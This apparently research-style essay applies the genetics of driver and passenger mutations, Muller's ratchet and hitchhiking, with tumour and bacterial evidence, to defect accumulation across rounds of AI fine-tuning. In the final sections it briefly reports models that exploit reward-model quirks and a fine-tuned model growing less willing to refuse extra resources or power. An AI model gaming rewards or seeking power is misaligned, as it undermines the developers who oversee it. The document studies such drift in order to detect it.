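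The simulated tumours grew in a sawtooth pattern. Each time a driver took over, the number of cells jumped, then slowly fell as passengers accumulated, until the next driver arrived. Tumours that reached a million cells had 15 to 20 drivers and typically hundreds of harmful passengers. Others shrank and died out, sometimes after long periods at a small size.

McFarland, Mirny and Korolev (2014), in *A tug-of-war between driver and passenger mutations*, worked out the size that separates the two outcomes. In a tumour of *N* cells, *NV* drivers arise per generation. Each has a probability of about *b* of taking over (half the earlier figure, because chance has more influence in a model with random births and deaths) and then adds *Nb* cells. Drivers therefore add *VN*²*b*² cells per generation on average. Meanwhile, *NU* passengers arise. If selection hardly affects them, each has a chance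 of 1/*N* of becoming universal, and it then removes *Ns* cells. The total loss is *NUs*. Gains and losses are equal at the critical population size,

*N** = *Us* / (*Vb*²)

The critical size is about 700 cells for the typical values in the earlier simulations. A tumour above that size usually grows, which brings more drivers, while a smaller one usually shrinks and drivers become rarer, although several drivers in quick succession can still rescue it. Doubling the strength of drivers reduces the critical size to a quarter. Raising the mutation rate does not change the critical size in this simple version, because *U* and *V* rise together.

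A high mutation rate can also stop adaptation in another way. When mutation and selection are in balance, the average cell is less fit than the cells with the fewest harmful mutations by a fraction of about *U*. A driver usually arises in an ordinary cell, so it must raise fitness by more than *U* to make that cell's descendants the fittest in the tumour. If *U* exceeds the driver's benefit *b*, drivers almost never take over, and the tumour declines however large it is.

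### Evidence from cancer genomes

The tug-of-war model predicts that most small growths never become cancers. Using studies of breast tissue, McFarland and colleagues estimated that at least ten precancerous growths form per woman per year. Breast cancer incidence levels off in old age at about one case per 100 women per year, so only about one growth in 1,000 becomes a cancer. In a model with drivers alone, every growth would eventually become a cancer. The levelling off supports the prediction that most growths never do, but it doesn't show that passengers are the reason.

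A more specific prediction is that the numbers of drivers and passengers should rise together in a straight line, because a tumour with more passengers needs more drivers to compensate. McFarland and colleagues found this pattern in over 700 tumours of the breast, colon, lung and skin, although the weakest correlation had a p-value of about 0.08. The slopes imply that one driver offsets between 21 and 193 passengers. Older tumours and those with high mutation rates would also tend to have more mutations of both kinds, but the correlation remained after the researchers accounted for tumour stage and mutation rate.

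The 2013 paper tested whether passengers are harmful. It scored 116,977 cancer mutations with PolyPhen, a program that estimates how much a mutation damages a protein from how rarely that part of the protein has changed during evolution. Passengers were much more damaging than common human genetic variants and only slightly less damaging than randomly generated mutations. Selection had therefore removed few of the damaging ones. Damage to a protein may not harm a tumour that doesn't need it, but passengers in genes that nearly all cells use had equally high damage scores.

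Other researchers have argued that most passengers are neutral. *Cancers adapt to their mutational load by buffering protein misfolding stress* describes their reasoning that many genes matter to a whole organism, especially during its development, but not to the growth of a single cell line. Mutations in those genes would then be under relaxed selection. In the hitchhiking and ratchet explanations, passengers do harm the tumour, but selection cannot separate them from the rest of the genome.

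Tilk and colleagues compared these explanations in 10,288 tumours using *dN*/*dS*, the ratio of mutations that change a protein to mutations that do not, adjusted for how often each kind arises. In genes without drivers, neutral mutations would produce a ratio of one, and a lower ratio means that selection has removed some of the protein-changing mutations. The ratio was 0.56 in tumours with at most three mutations in their protein-coding genes and 0.93 in those with more than ten. If tumours did not need these genes, the ratio should have been close to one in both groups. The difference suggests that selection works when a genome has few mutations and fails when many are linked together.

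This is good evidence that relaxed selection is not the whole explanation, but the first group contained only 83 tumours. When the researchers drew equally small samples of mutations from the second group, 1.7% of the samples had a ratio below 0.56. The assumption that passengers do not help tumours is also uncertain. *Decoding human cancer with whole genome sequencing* reports a study in which many mutations classed as passengers appeared to promote cancer through their combined effect.

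### A driver worth 5%

Suppose a driver mutation that raises fitness by 5% arises in a cell with passenger mutations that each lower it by 0.5%. If the effects add, nine passengers leave a net advantage of 0.5% and a tenth removes it, so a successful driver can carry at most nine. The limit is the same if the effects multiply. Compared with a cell that has none of these mutations, the cell would then be about 0.4% fitter with nine passengers and 0.1% less fit with ten.

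The expected number depends on how many harmful mutations cells have when the driver arises. Suppose one newborn cell in 200 acquires a new harmful mutation, so that *U* = 0.005. By Haigh's formula, the average cell then has *U*/*s* = 1 harmful mutation, and 37% of cells have none. A driver's chance of taking over is roughly proportional to the advantage left after subtracting the harm from the cell's other mutations, so drivers succeed more often in cells with fewer harmful mutations. The table combines the two effects, following the method that McFarland and colleagues used for tumours.

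| Harmful mutations already in the cell | Share of all cells | Advantage left to the driver | Share of successful drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 5.0% | 41% |
| 1 | 37% | 4.5% | 37% |
| 2 | 18% | 4.0% | 16% |
| 3 | 6% | 3.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 1% |
| 9 | 0.0001% | 0.5% | 0.00001% |

A successful driver starts with 0.9 passengers on average. Good and Desai's formula adds another 0.09 for driver-first hitchhiking, so the expected total is about one. The driver could carry nine, but only one cell in a million has that many harmful mutations, and a driver that arises in such a cell has about a tenth of the usual chance of taking over.

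The maximum number of passengers depends on *b*/*s*, but the expected number is close to *U*/*s* if drivers are rare. Doubling the driver's benefit to 10% would double the maximum and hardly change the expected number. If each passenger reduced fitness by 0.25% instead of 0.5%, a successful driver would start with about 1.9 of them, and their total harm would be almost the same. The number of passengers is therefore a poor measure of their total harm unless one also knows how harmful each one is.

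### How hitchhiking differs from the ratchet

Hitchhiking can cause permanent damage even in a population large enough to stop the ratchet. With a population of 1,000,000, the example above has about 368,000 clean cells. The product *n*₀*s* is about 1,800, so the ratchet will practically never click. But 59% of successful drivers arise in cells that already have at least one harmful mutation, and when such a driver takes over, every clean cell disappears.

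Hitchhiking can add damage only while the population is adapting. If no more beneficial mutations arise, this population stops accumulating damage, but the population with 45 clean individuals in the earlier examples continues to lose its least damaged class.

The two processes also have opposite effects on fitness. A driver takes over because the genome carrying it is fitter than its competitors, even with the passengers. A click of the ratchet leaves the population's best members less fit than before. Falling fitness in a constant environment is therefore a sign of the ratchet, while hitchhiking can add harmful mutations even as fitness rises steadily.

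Recombination can undo a click of the ratchet as long as intact copies of the damaged genes remain. After a driver mutation takes over, the whole population descends from the same cell, so no intact copies remain of the genes that its passengers damaged.

### When the two act together

Both processes become important when the mutation rate is high. If *U* in the example rises tenfold to 0.05, the average cell has ten harmful mutations, and only about 45 cells in a million have none. The product *n*₀*s* falls to 0.2, so the ratchet clicks often. The driver's benefit is now no larger than the fitness the average cell has lost to harmful mutations. The driver can take over only if it arises in a cell with fewer harmful mutations than average, or if the ratchet has already eliminated such cells.

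The ratchet can therefore help drivers in damaged cells. Suppose a driver that raises fitness by 5% arises in a cell whose passengers lower it by 5.5%. That cell's descendants cannot replace a class of cells with no harmful mutations. But if the clean class dies out by chance, and the best remaining cells each have one mutation that lowers fitness by 0.5%, the driver's cell is as fit as they are. After the next click, it is fitter. The ratchet and hitchhiking together then make the passengers permanent. The ratchet also slows adaptation, because drivers that arise in damaged cells have a smaller advantage, and the longer wait between drivers gives the ratchet more time to click.

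A driver mutation also speeds up the ratchet. Its clone begins as a single cell, and McFarland and colleagues found that the ratchet is especially rapid while the clone is still small. At that stage, the clone has few cells without new harmful mutations, and it can easily lose them all by chance. The growing clone can therefore acquire harmful mutations beyond those it inherited from the first cell.

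Tilk and colleagues estimated how much hitchhiking and Muller's ratchet each contribute to the build-up of harmful mutations in tumours. They fitted a simulation to data on mutations and on cancer incidence at different ages. In a typical simulated cancer, five drivers together raised fitness by 119% and the passengers together lowered it by 46%, though the researchers call these fitness estimates "highly provisional". Only about 5% of the passengers had accumulated through hitchhiking, and most of the rest through the ratchet.

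Hitchhiking's small share fits the conditions in the model. The simulated tumours began with between 1 and 100 cells, and those that became cancers typically had about 0.08 new harmful mutations per division. With so few cells and so many mutations, the cells with the fewest harmful mutations are easily lost. There are also only five opportunities for hitchhiking, one for each driver. In the population of a million cells with *U* = 0.005, practically all of the permanent damage would come from hitchhiking.

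## What experiments with microbes show about hidden decay under rising fitness

Bacteria and yeast survive freezing, so an experimenter can store samples as the cells evolve, revive them years later and compare descendants with ancestors under the same conditions, much as a developer can rerun an old checkpoint. Researchers who study tumours rarely have living cells from every stage of growth, so they infer much of the history from the mutations they find at the end. Yeast also reproduce quickly and can pass through 1,000 generations in little more than three months.

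### Lines that pass through a single cell

A mutation-accumulation experiment removes nearly all selection by repeatedly reducing a line of bacteria to one cell. The experimenter spreads bacteria thinly on a plate, so that each cell grows into a separate colony, then picks one colony at random and spreads some of its cells on a new plate. The line passes through a single cell about every 25 generations, the time a colony takes to reach 30 million cells. All later cells in the line inherit any mutation in that single cell. Unless a mutation is lethal or nearly so, the harm it does hardly affects its chance of being in the chosen cell.

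Harmful mutations therefore build up at close to the full rate *U*. If one newborn in 1,000 acquires a harmful mutation that reduces fitness by 2%, a line will have about ten such mutations after 10,000 generations, and its fitness will be about 18% lower.

Experiments of this kind confirm that selection almost disappears. *Mutator genomes decay, despite sustained fitness gains, in a long-term experiment* (Couce, Caudwell and colleagues, 2017) describes two that used *E. coli* with faulty DNA repair. Mutations that changed a protein survived about as often as silent ones, which leave the protein as it was. The paper also cites an estimate that *Salmonella* with the same kind of fault, when passed through single cells, can lose a million letters of DNA, about a fifth of the genome, in as few as 365,000 generations, or 2.7 letters per generation.

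A developer who keeps one checkpoint per round also reduces the lineage to a single copy. The developer chooses by the headline metric, so the choice is effectively random for any untracked property unrelated to that metric. A large defect in such a property is about as likely as a small one to be in the chosen checkpoint, and no other copy remains in the lineage to replace that checkpoint.

The comparison is weaker for performance on the task developers measure. Fine-tuning improves that performance, whereas a bacterial line becomes worse at growing when its colonies are picked at random. In this respect, a fine-tuned model is more like an adapting population.

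### How many mutations take over together

Lang, Rice and colleagues (2013), in *Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*, followed asexual yeast for 1,000 generations as it adapted to a rich growth medium. Fourteen populations had about a million cells each, and 26 had about 100,000. The researchers sequenced each population at 12 time points and found 1,020 mutations that reached a frequency of at least about 10%. Of these, 253 spread to every cell in their population, an average of six per population.

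Mutations usually rose or fell in frequency in groups, whose members appeared at about the same time in genes with unrelated functions. Lang and colleagues call such a group a cohort. Cohorts often competed within a population, and a beneficial mutation could reach a high frequency and still die out because a rival cohort was fitter.

To find the drivers, Lang and colleagues looked for genes that had mutated more often than expected by chance. Chance predicted two genes with three or more mutations, but they found 24. These genes contained 14% of the mutations, and 37% of the mutations in them spread to the whole population, compared with 23% of other mutations that changed a protein. That gap is small, given that the first group contains likely drivers and the second must include many passengers. A mutation's success depended on the fitness of the whole genome that carried it. After the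 researchers accounted for how fast that genome was spreading at first, a probable driver was no more likely to take over than a silent mutation.

Counting repeated mutations misses any driver in a gene that mutated only once. Crossing evolved yeast with its ancestor is a more direct test, because the offspring inherit the mutations in different combinations. Lang and colleagues did this with a population in which three mutations had spread and cells had become 4.3% fitter. They measured the fitness of 80 offspring and found that two of the mutations were beneficial and the third had no effect.

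Biologists later used a similar method on 11 evolved yeast lineages and identified 31 cohorts. They tested 116 mutations, and nearly 80% had no detectable effect on fitness. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* counts about 3% as detectably harmful, and only one mutation reduced fitness by more than 1%. That leaves about 20 drivers. If all 116 mutations belonged to cohorts, each cohort had fewer than four on average, and often only one was a driver.

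A third of the cohorts had no identifiable driver. Their drivers may have been too weak for the test to detect, or of a kind the sequencing missed, such as an extra copy of a long stretch of DNA. Some mutations are also beneficial mainly in combination. For example, mutations in the genes *hsl7* and *kel1* arose together in one cohort and raised fitness by more than the sum of their separate effects.

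### Harmful passengers with and without sex

Yeast can reproduce with or without sex, so researchers can test whether recombination removes passenger mutations. In one test, six populations mated every 90 generations and twelve never did. All of them adapted to the same medium for about 1,000 generations, each with an effective size of about 100,000 cells. The sexual populations gained more fitness.

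The researchers sequenced four asexual and four sexual populations. In the asexual ones, 143 of the 183 mutations they detected had taken over by the end. Silent mutations took over almost as often as those that changed a protein (74% against 79%), so selection hardly distinguished between them. In the sexual populations, only 27 of 167 mutations took over, and none of the 22 silent ones did. Crosses with the ancestor showed that some of the mutations that took over in the asexual populations were clearly harmful. The researchers found no such mutations in the sexual populations, which is direct evidence for the predicted role of recombination.

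Testing a mutation only in the ancestor can make a driver look like a harmful passenger. A mutation in the gene *MET2* took over in a sexual population, yet it was strongly harmful when researchers put it into the ancestor. It was beneficial in an evolved cell from the same population, because mutations that had spread earlier had changed its effect.

These results seem to conflict with the tests on the 11 lineages, where harmful mutations were scarce, but those tests may have missed mildly harmful ones. The 2024 comparison of mutation types that supplied the count of 116 estimates that only 7.5% of spontaneous yeast mutations reduce growth by more than 1%, while another 88% are harmful but milder. Most tests would class the milder ones as neutral. Twenty passengers that each reduce fitness by 0.2% would together reduce it by about 4%, even though testing each one separately might reveal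 no harm. This explanation is plausible but indirect, because the estimate describes mutations as they arise, before selection has removed any.

### Bacteria whose genomes decayed as they adapted

The yeast experiments measured fitness in the medium where the populations had evolved. An untracked property is more like an ability that the cells never use. The best evidence on unused abilities comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988. He founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from almost identical ancestors and gave them glucose as their only usable food. Each day, the experimenters move 1% of each culture to fresh medium, where the bacteria double between six and seven times before the glucose runs out. After 20,000 generations, or about eight years, the bacteria were about 70% fitter than the ancestor in direct competition, and their fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations.

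Six of the populations became mutators, meaning that faults in DNA repair raised their mutation rates, by up to about 100 times. To find out whether selection had prevented their genomes from decaying, Couce and colleagues compared these genomes with those of mutators from single-cell experiments and of two natural strains of *E. coli* that had diverged over more than 20 million years.

The method was to find what best predicted where mutations had occurred. As in the tumour studies, effective selection should leave mostly silent or mild mutations. Without it, where mutations occur should depend on chemistry, since some letters of DNA are more likely to mutate when they have certain neighbours. In the natural strains, a silent mutation was 16.6 times as likely to be present as one that changed a protein. Whether a mutation changed a protein, and how damaging the change was likely to be, accounted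 for 87% of the variation that the statistical model explained. In Lenski's mutators, all the selection-related factors together accounted for under 3%, hardly more than in the single-cell lines.

This similarity is striking because the single-cell lines lost fitness, while Lenski's populations of around ten million gained it. The fastest DNA loss that Couce and colleagues observed was also comparable, at a million letters in about 600,000 generations. Over 50,000 generations, that would be about 83,000 letters, or 2% of the genome.

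Relaxed selection could explain part of the decay, since bacteria that live on glucose can do without many of their genes. Couce and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 544 genes that the bacteria could not lose without dying or becoming much less fit. The effect of a mutation on the protein now accounted for 13.6% of the explained variation, up from 0.4%, so selection was stronger in these genes, as expected. But the chemistry of mutation still accounted for 85.6%. They attribute this to hitchhiking, because every successful driver in a mutator brings so many passengers with it that they hide the traces of selection.

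The result covers only mutators, because the other six populations had too few mutations for the same analysis. Damage to the genome also doesn't necessarily mean that the cells lost abilities, since many of the changes may not affect what a cell can do.

### Why did the bacteria get worse at using other foods?

Other researchers measured abilities directly by testing how well the bacteria used foods they had not encountered during the experiment. Any decline has two competing explanations.

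One explanation is a trade-off, in which the same mutation improves growth on glucose and impairs growth on another food. Geneticists call this antagonistic pleiotropy. The other is mutation accumulation, the process that the single-cell experiments isolate. Here, separate mutations impair the use of other foods but have little or no effect on growth on glucose, so they can spread by drift or by hitchhiking with a beneficial mutation. Recombination could in principle separate these harmful mutations from the beneficial ones, but it cannot separate the two effects of a single mutation.

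Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, a dissertation supervised by Lenski, used three tests to decide between them:

- **Similarity.** Trade-offs should make most of the populations lose the same abilities, if they adapt to glucose in similar ways. Accumulation should damage different abilities in different populations.
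- **Timing.** Trade-offs should cause most losses while fitness is rising fastest. Accumulation should cause them at a steady rate.
- **Mutation rate.** Accumulation should damage mutators far more than other lines. Trade-offs should damage both about equally, as long as mutators adapt no faster.

Cooper grew samples from generations 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 on plates with 95 foods and a dye that changes as cells respire. Sixty-four of the foods gave useful results. By generation 2,000, the populations as a group had become worse at using nine of them. The number rose to 16 by generation 10,000 and was still 16 at generation 20,000. Fitness also changed mostly early, rising about ten times as fast in the first 5,000 generations as in the last 5,000. The timing of the losses, like their similarity, therefore favoured trade-offs as the explanation.

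Mutation rates also gave evidence against mutation accumulation as the main cause. Three populations had been mutators for most of the experiment. Cooper roughly estimated that if accumulation had given an ordinary population one detectable mutation affecting its use of food by generation 10,000, the three mutators should have had about 76, 70 and 15. Yet the range of foods they could use was not significantly narrower than that of the other populations.

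Cooper, Bennett and Lenski (2001), in *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations*, applied the tests of timing and mutation rate to bacteria that had evolved at 37°C and become worse at growing in extreme heat and cold. Most of the change came early, and mutators had not declined more than other lines, so trade-offs again seemed the better explanation.

Cooper recognised that the timing test had a weakness, because hitchhiking could also produce an early burst of losses that looks like the result of trade-offs. Mutations that are slightly harmful in glucose need a driver to spread, and drivers were most frequent early on. But Cooper thought hitchhiking could not easily explain why so many populations had lost the same abilities.

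### A faulty measurement

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the dye test and extended it to generation 50,000. They got similar results but also tested glucose, which the original analysis had left out. The dye readings suggested that the bacteria had become worse at using glucose, the one food they had spent decades adapting to. One population had evolved to live on citrate, a chemical in the medium that the ancestor could not use, yet its citrate reading was no higher than those of the other populations. The evolved cells had apparently become worse at changing the dye, whatever they were eating.

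Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth itself, in shaken cultures that resembled the original flasks. Dye readings explained only 18% of the variation in growth rate. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the cells changed the dye but did not grow.

The table shows their results for 22 foods, separating mutators from lines with a normal mutation rate. Each test of one line on one food counts once. Four of the 12 lines were mutators at generation 20,000, and seven of 13 were at generation 50,000. There were 13 lines at the later point because the researchers tested two from one population.

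| Generation | Mutation rate | Grew faster than the ancestor | Grew more slowly | Share slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Normal | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| 20,000 | High | 47 | 41 | 47% |
| 50,000 | Normal | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| 50,000 | High | 39 | 115 | 75% |

These figures reverse the earlier conclusion. Most of the gain in fitness had already happened by generation 20,000, yet at that point improvements outnumbered losses even in the mutators. Most of the decline came later and was concentrated in lines with high mutation rates. Five of the seven mutators had become worse on nearly every alternative food. Most populations did not share the same losses, even though Leiby and Marx had chosen their foods largely from those on which the dye test had shown shared declines.

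Temperature provided a clue to the cause. Many mutations make a protein less stable without destroying it, and an unstable protein often works better when it is cooler. At generation 50,000, the mutators grew better relative to the ancestor at 30°C than at 37°C in 98 cases and worse in 37 cases. Lines with a normal mutation rate showed no such difference. Cooling also restored growth in 35 of the 61 cases where mutators had completely lost the ability to grow on a food, so many of the abilities that looked lost were only damaged. The mutators did not show this pattern at generation 20,000, which means the repair fault did not cause it without thousands of generations of extra mutations.

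Compared with the ancestor, the lines with a normal mutation rate grew faster on more of these foods than they grew slower on, even after 50,000 generations with no apparent need for them. Disuse alone had done little measurable damage because few mutations had occurred. An ordinary line acquires mutations at about a hundredth of a mutator's rate. One mutator had 627 point mutations by generation 40,000, of which 513 changed a protein.

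Some of the foods may have been useful to the bacteria. The bacteria release acetate into the flask, and their most consistent improvement by generation 20,000 was in growth on acetate. Dead cells may have supplied other foods. An ability that the experimenters never measured or rewarded could still have helped the bacteria survive. The losses were also hard to predict. Growth did not decline more on foods that need many genes not used for glucose, or on foods that the cell processes very differently from glucose.

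### How much the tests can settle

None of the three tests is conclusive alone. Leiby and Marx point out that trade-offs need not cause the same losses in every population, since populations can adapt to glucose through different mutations, and the same mutation can have different side effects in different genomes. The most beneficial mutations need not have the largest side effects, so trade-offs could also appear late. Similar losses can also arise without trade-offs. Cooper cites an experiment by Funchain and colleagues in which mutator lines passed through severe bottlenecks and lost fitness. When several lines lost the same ability, it was because certain genes mutated unusually often.

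The mutation-rate test is stronger, because trade-offs can't easily explain a difference between mutators and other lines if both adapt equally fast. But a high mutation rate also produces more beneficial mutations. *Inactivation of a Mismatch-Repair System Diversifies Genotypic Landscape of Escherichia coli* reports that after a short period of adaptation, mutators grew better than ordinary bacteria on various other foods. They had probably acquired more mutations with broad benefits. In Lenski's populations the harm became clear only after tens of thousands of generations, so a test that ends early can miss it or even suggest the opposite. The result may also depend on the environment, as *The problem of mediocre generalists*, a review of how pathogens adapt to different hosts, notes about a separate experiment.

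The tests do not show how the damaging mutations spread. The theory of passengers predicts that mutations with no effect in glucose would spread through a whole population at the same average rate by drift or by hitchhiking. Muller's ratchet was probably not the main process in these populations, because fitness in glucose kept rising.

Testing one mutation at a time is the surest way to identify a trade-off. In *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations*, Sane, Miranda and Agashe (2018) tested 80 single mutations from *E. coli* lines that had evolved under very weak selection. About 46% affected growth on more than one food, but only 11% helped on one and harmed on another. Among beneficial mutations, about 4% showed this trade-off. Early drivers in Lenski's experiment also seem to have had mostly good side effects. *The Origins of Specialization* describes an early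 strain with five beneficial mutations that showed 171 relative gains and 32 losses in a screen of respiration. That screen used the same kind of dye test, so its counts deserve some caution.

At least one loss in Lenski's experiment did involve a trade-off. All 12 populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. Cooper found that a mobile piece of DNA next to the ribose genes made them unusually easy to delete, and that cells with only this deletion grew slightly better in glucose. This benefit was too small to explain how quickly the deletion spread. Cooper's calculations suggest that the deletion arose repeatedly in every population, spread a little because of its own benefit, and then hitchhiked with driver mutations that were much more beneficial.

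## Carrying the theory over to repeated fine-tuning

The genetic models can help predict defects in fine-tuned AI models only if their quantities have counterparts that developers could measure. Some quantities have close counterparts, but others fit badly.

| In the genetic models | In repeated fine-tuning | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | One round | Good |
| Linkage | All the changes in a checkpoint stay together | Very good |
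| Population size, *N* | Candidates compared in a round | Loose, because there are few and only one survives |
| Mutation | A side effect of training | Loose, because training is directed |
| Mutation rate, *U* | New defects per candidate per round | Good, though the rate can change with the data |
| Harm, *s* | The defect's cost on the headline metric | Good, though the cost is often zero |
| Benefit of a driver, *b* | A gain on the headline metric | Good, though such gains are common |

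Linkage is the part of the theory that best fits repeated fine-tuning. If one candidate model scores highest on coding and another has the best Portuguese, the developers can keep only one, unless they merge the two.

The number of candidate models is tiny by biological standards. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) tried three settings for one training method and four for another, and kept one for each method. When developers keep only one candidate from a round, an undamaged candidate is lost if they choose another.

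Suppose the coding model has 50 untracked properties, and each has a 5% chance of damage in any one training run. Candidates then have 2.5 new defects on average, and about 8% have none. If the runs are independent, a group of eight includes at least one undamaged candidate about 47% of the time. But if the coding score is unrelated to the damage, the developers will keep an undamaged candidate in only 8% of rounds. In the other 92%, the lineage loses its least damaged version. Defects therefore accumulate at nearly the full rate *U*, as harmful mutations do in bacterial lines that pass through a single cell.

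The harm *s* has to be adapted to fine-tuning, because in Haigh's model lower fitness only reduces the number of offspring, while in a round of fine-tuning only the winning candidate leaves any. Suppose the measured scores of eight candidates vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Each candidate has a 12.5% chance of winning. A defect that lowers the headline metric by 0.1 points reduces its carrier's chance to about 11.3%, and one that lowers it by a whole point reduces the chance to about 4%. Choosing by score therefore gives some protection against defects that clearly hurt the score, but none against bad Portuguese spelling if the coding problems never involve Portuguese.

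### Random and directed changes

Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful. Most fine-tuning instead calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the training objective, and adjusts the weights to improve that objective. Improvements do not have to wait for a chance mutation, so almost every round has a driver. Side effects are not purely random either. If coding and Portuguese depend on some of the same weights, training on code may push the Portuguese score in the same direction every round, whether up or down.

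Damage from directed training may also speed up. In Haigh's model, mutations arrive at a constant rate, but a theorem in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) implies that the loss of a skill such as safe behaviour can at first grow at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. Doubling a short training run would then multiply the minimum loss of skill by 16. The theorem depends on assumptions about how the training objective curves as the weights change, and it covers only the early part of training.

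A less common method, evolution strategies, is closer to biological mutation. At each step, Hoy and colleagues made 30 copies of a model, randomly changed all the weights in each copy and scored the copies on a task. They then moved the original model's weights towards the changes in high-scoring copies and away from those in low-scoring ones. They compared this with GRPO, the gradient-based reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1, on four tasks in a row. Both methods reached similar scores, but evolution strategies moved the weights about 100 times as far.

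Nearly all of that movement was a random walk, as if each weight went up or down by chance at every step. The expected squared distance from the starting point in such a walk is

*α*²*Td*/*N*

where *α* is the size of a step, *T* is the number of steps, *d* is the number of weights and *N* is the number of copies scored per step. For a model with four billion weights, the settings that the researchers used give a distance of about 87 after the first task's 100 steps. They measured 87.3. After all four tasks the distance was 173, almost exactly the doubling that the formula predicts. Scoring more copies makes the walk shorter, much as a larger population reduces drift, but it does so by averaging out the random changes and not by preserving undamaged copies.

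Over the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.7 points with evolution strategies, the random method, and rose by 0.8 points with GRPO. But on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, scores rose by 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. The distance the weights move is a poor measure of damage on its own, because when the researchers pushed the weights further in the direction GRPO had found, general abilities declined faster per unit of distance than in a random direction.

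Chance also plays a large part in gradient-based training. Hoy and colleagues ran the same GRPO training on chemistry data with three random seeds and measured how much it changed the model's answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. On a scale where zero means no change, the side effect was almost absent in two runs (0.03 and 0.04) and very large in the third (4.4). The idea of genetic drift therefore still applies to directed training, but only to the part of a side effect that differs from run to run.

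### Five explanations of the same defect

Suppose the tenth version of the coding model no longer keeps to a word limit. At least five processes could have caused this.

In the ratchet explanation, ignoring word limits lowers the coding score slightly, perhaps because some overlong answers get cut off. The effect is too small to reliably decide which candidate wins, so versions without the defect eventually disappear by chance. Under relaxed selection, the coding score does not depend on whether the model follows word limits, so selection does not oppose the loss. Many defects in untracked properties fit relaxed selection better than the ratchet, which requires at least some selection against the damage.

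In the hitchhiking explanation, one candidate became much better at debugging and, through a separate change, worse at keeping to word limits. The developers kept both changes because they were in the same checkpoint. In pleiotropy, a single change has both effects. For example, the model may solve more problems because it explains every step, which also makes its answers too long.

Finally, the reward itself may favour the unwanted behaviour. If a reward model scores longer answers higher, the fine-tuned model would learn to exceed word limits. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025), in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, mention language models that learned to use words such as "wedding" and "family" because a fixed reward model happened to score them highly.

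| Explanation | Growth with rounds | Same defect with other seeds? | Effect of stronger selection on the headline metric | Can developers keep the gain without the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratchet | Steady, even if the score stops rising | Usually not | Fewer defects | Yes |
| Relaxed selection | Steady, even if the score stops rising | Usually not | No effect | Yes |
| Hitchhiking | In bursts, with large gains | Usually not | More defects if gains and losses go together among candidates | Yes |
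| Pleiotropy | Follows the gain and stops with it | Yes | More defects | No |
| Reward favours the defect | Continues until the behaviour is universal | Yes | More defects | Yes, with a better reward |

"Stronger selection" here means comparing more candidates or measuring their scores more precisely. When the reward favours a defect, it also means training harder on that reward.

The way defects grow over time can rule out some of these explanations. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. With evolution strategies, the model's puzzle score had almost stopped rising after about 200 steps, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. Pleiotropy and hitchhiking do not easily explain a loss that continues after the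 gain has stopped, but random accumulation predicts it. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed steady. The researchers tracked only one older skill, so other skills may have changed differently.

Repeating a run with another seed helps separate chance from systematic effects. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on subtly harmful medical advice and asked it questions that tested whether it would turn down extra resources or power. It turned them down less often than a model trained on correct advice, by 12.1 percentage points in one run and 12.4 in another with a different seed. The close agreement suggests that the data caused the change.

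A repeatable defect can come from relaxed selection as well as from pleiotropy. Because training is directed, relaxed selection can produce the same loss every time, just as some bacterial genes mutate more often than others. The best way to tell the two causes apart is to try to remove the defect. If a few hundred examples with word limits restore the lost ability without changing the coding score, the coding gain did not depend on the defect. If the coding score falls whenever the ability returns, pleiotropy is more likely.

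### The Price equation

George Price's 1970 equation describes how the average of any trait changes when some members of a population become more common than others. The members can be organisms, candidate models or a single model's possible answers. Soubki and colleagues derived the equation for a model's answers.

Suppose a model gives answer *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, and the answer has a trait value *z*ᵢ, such as 1 if it begins with an apology and 0 if it does not. One training update multiplies the answer's probability by *w*ᵢ and may change its trait value by Δ*z*ᵢ. The change in the average trait is the new average minus the old one:

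Δ*z̄* = Σ *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ) − Σ *q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

The probabilities still add up to one after the update, so the average of *w* is one. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here makes Cov(*w*, *z*) equal to Σ *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ − Σ *q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ. Substituting this gives the Price equation:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The covariance is the effect of selection, and it is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more probable. The other term, in which E means the average, covers changes in the trait values themselves. In organisms, these occur when offspring differ from their parents. An answer that begins with an apology still begins with one after the update, so the term is zero for traits of this kind.

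For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers begin with an apology, and an update makes each of those answers 1.5 times as probable. The average of *wz* is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, and the average of *z* is 0.2. The covariance is 0.1, so the share of apologetic answers rises from 20% to 30%.

This can happen even when the reward has nothing to do with apologies. Soubki and colleagues simulated a simple model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality, which set its chance of earning a reward, and some answers also had a trait that never affected the reward. Training made the trait more common overall if it was more common among good answers, and less common if it was more common among bad ones. A trait that no answer had could not spread. The equation matched the simulated changes almost exactly and closely tracked changes in small language models.

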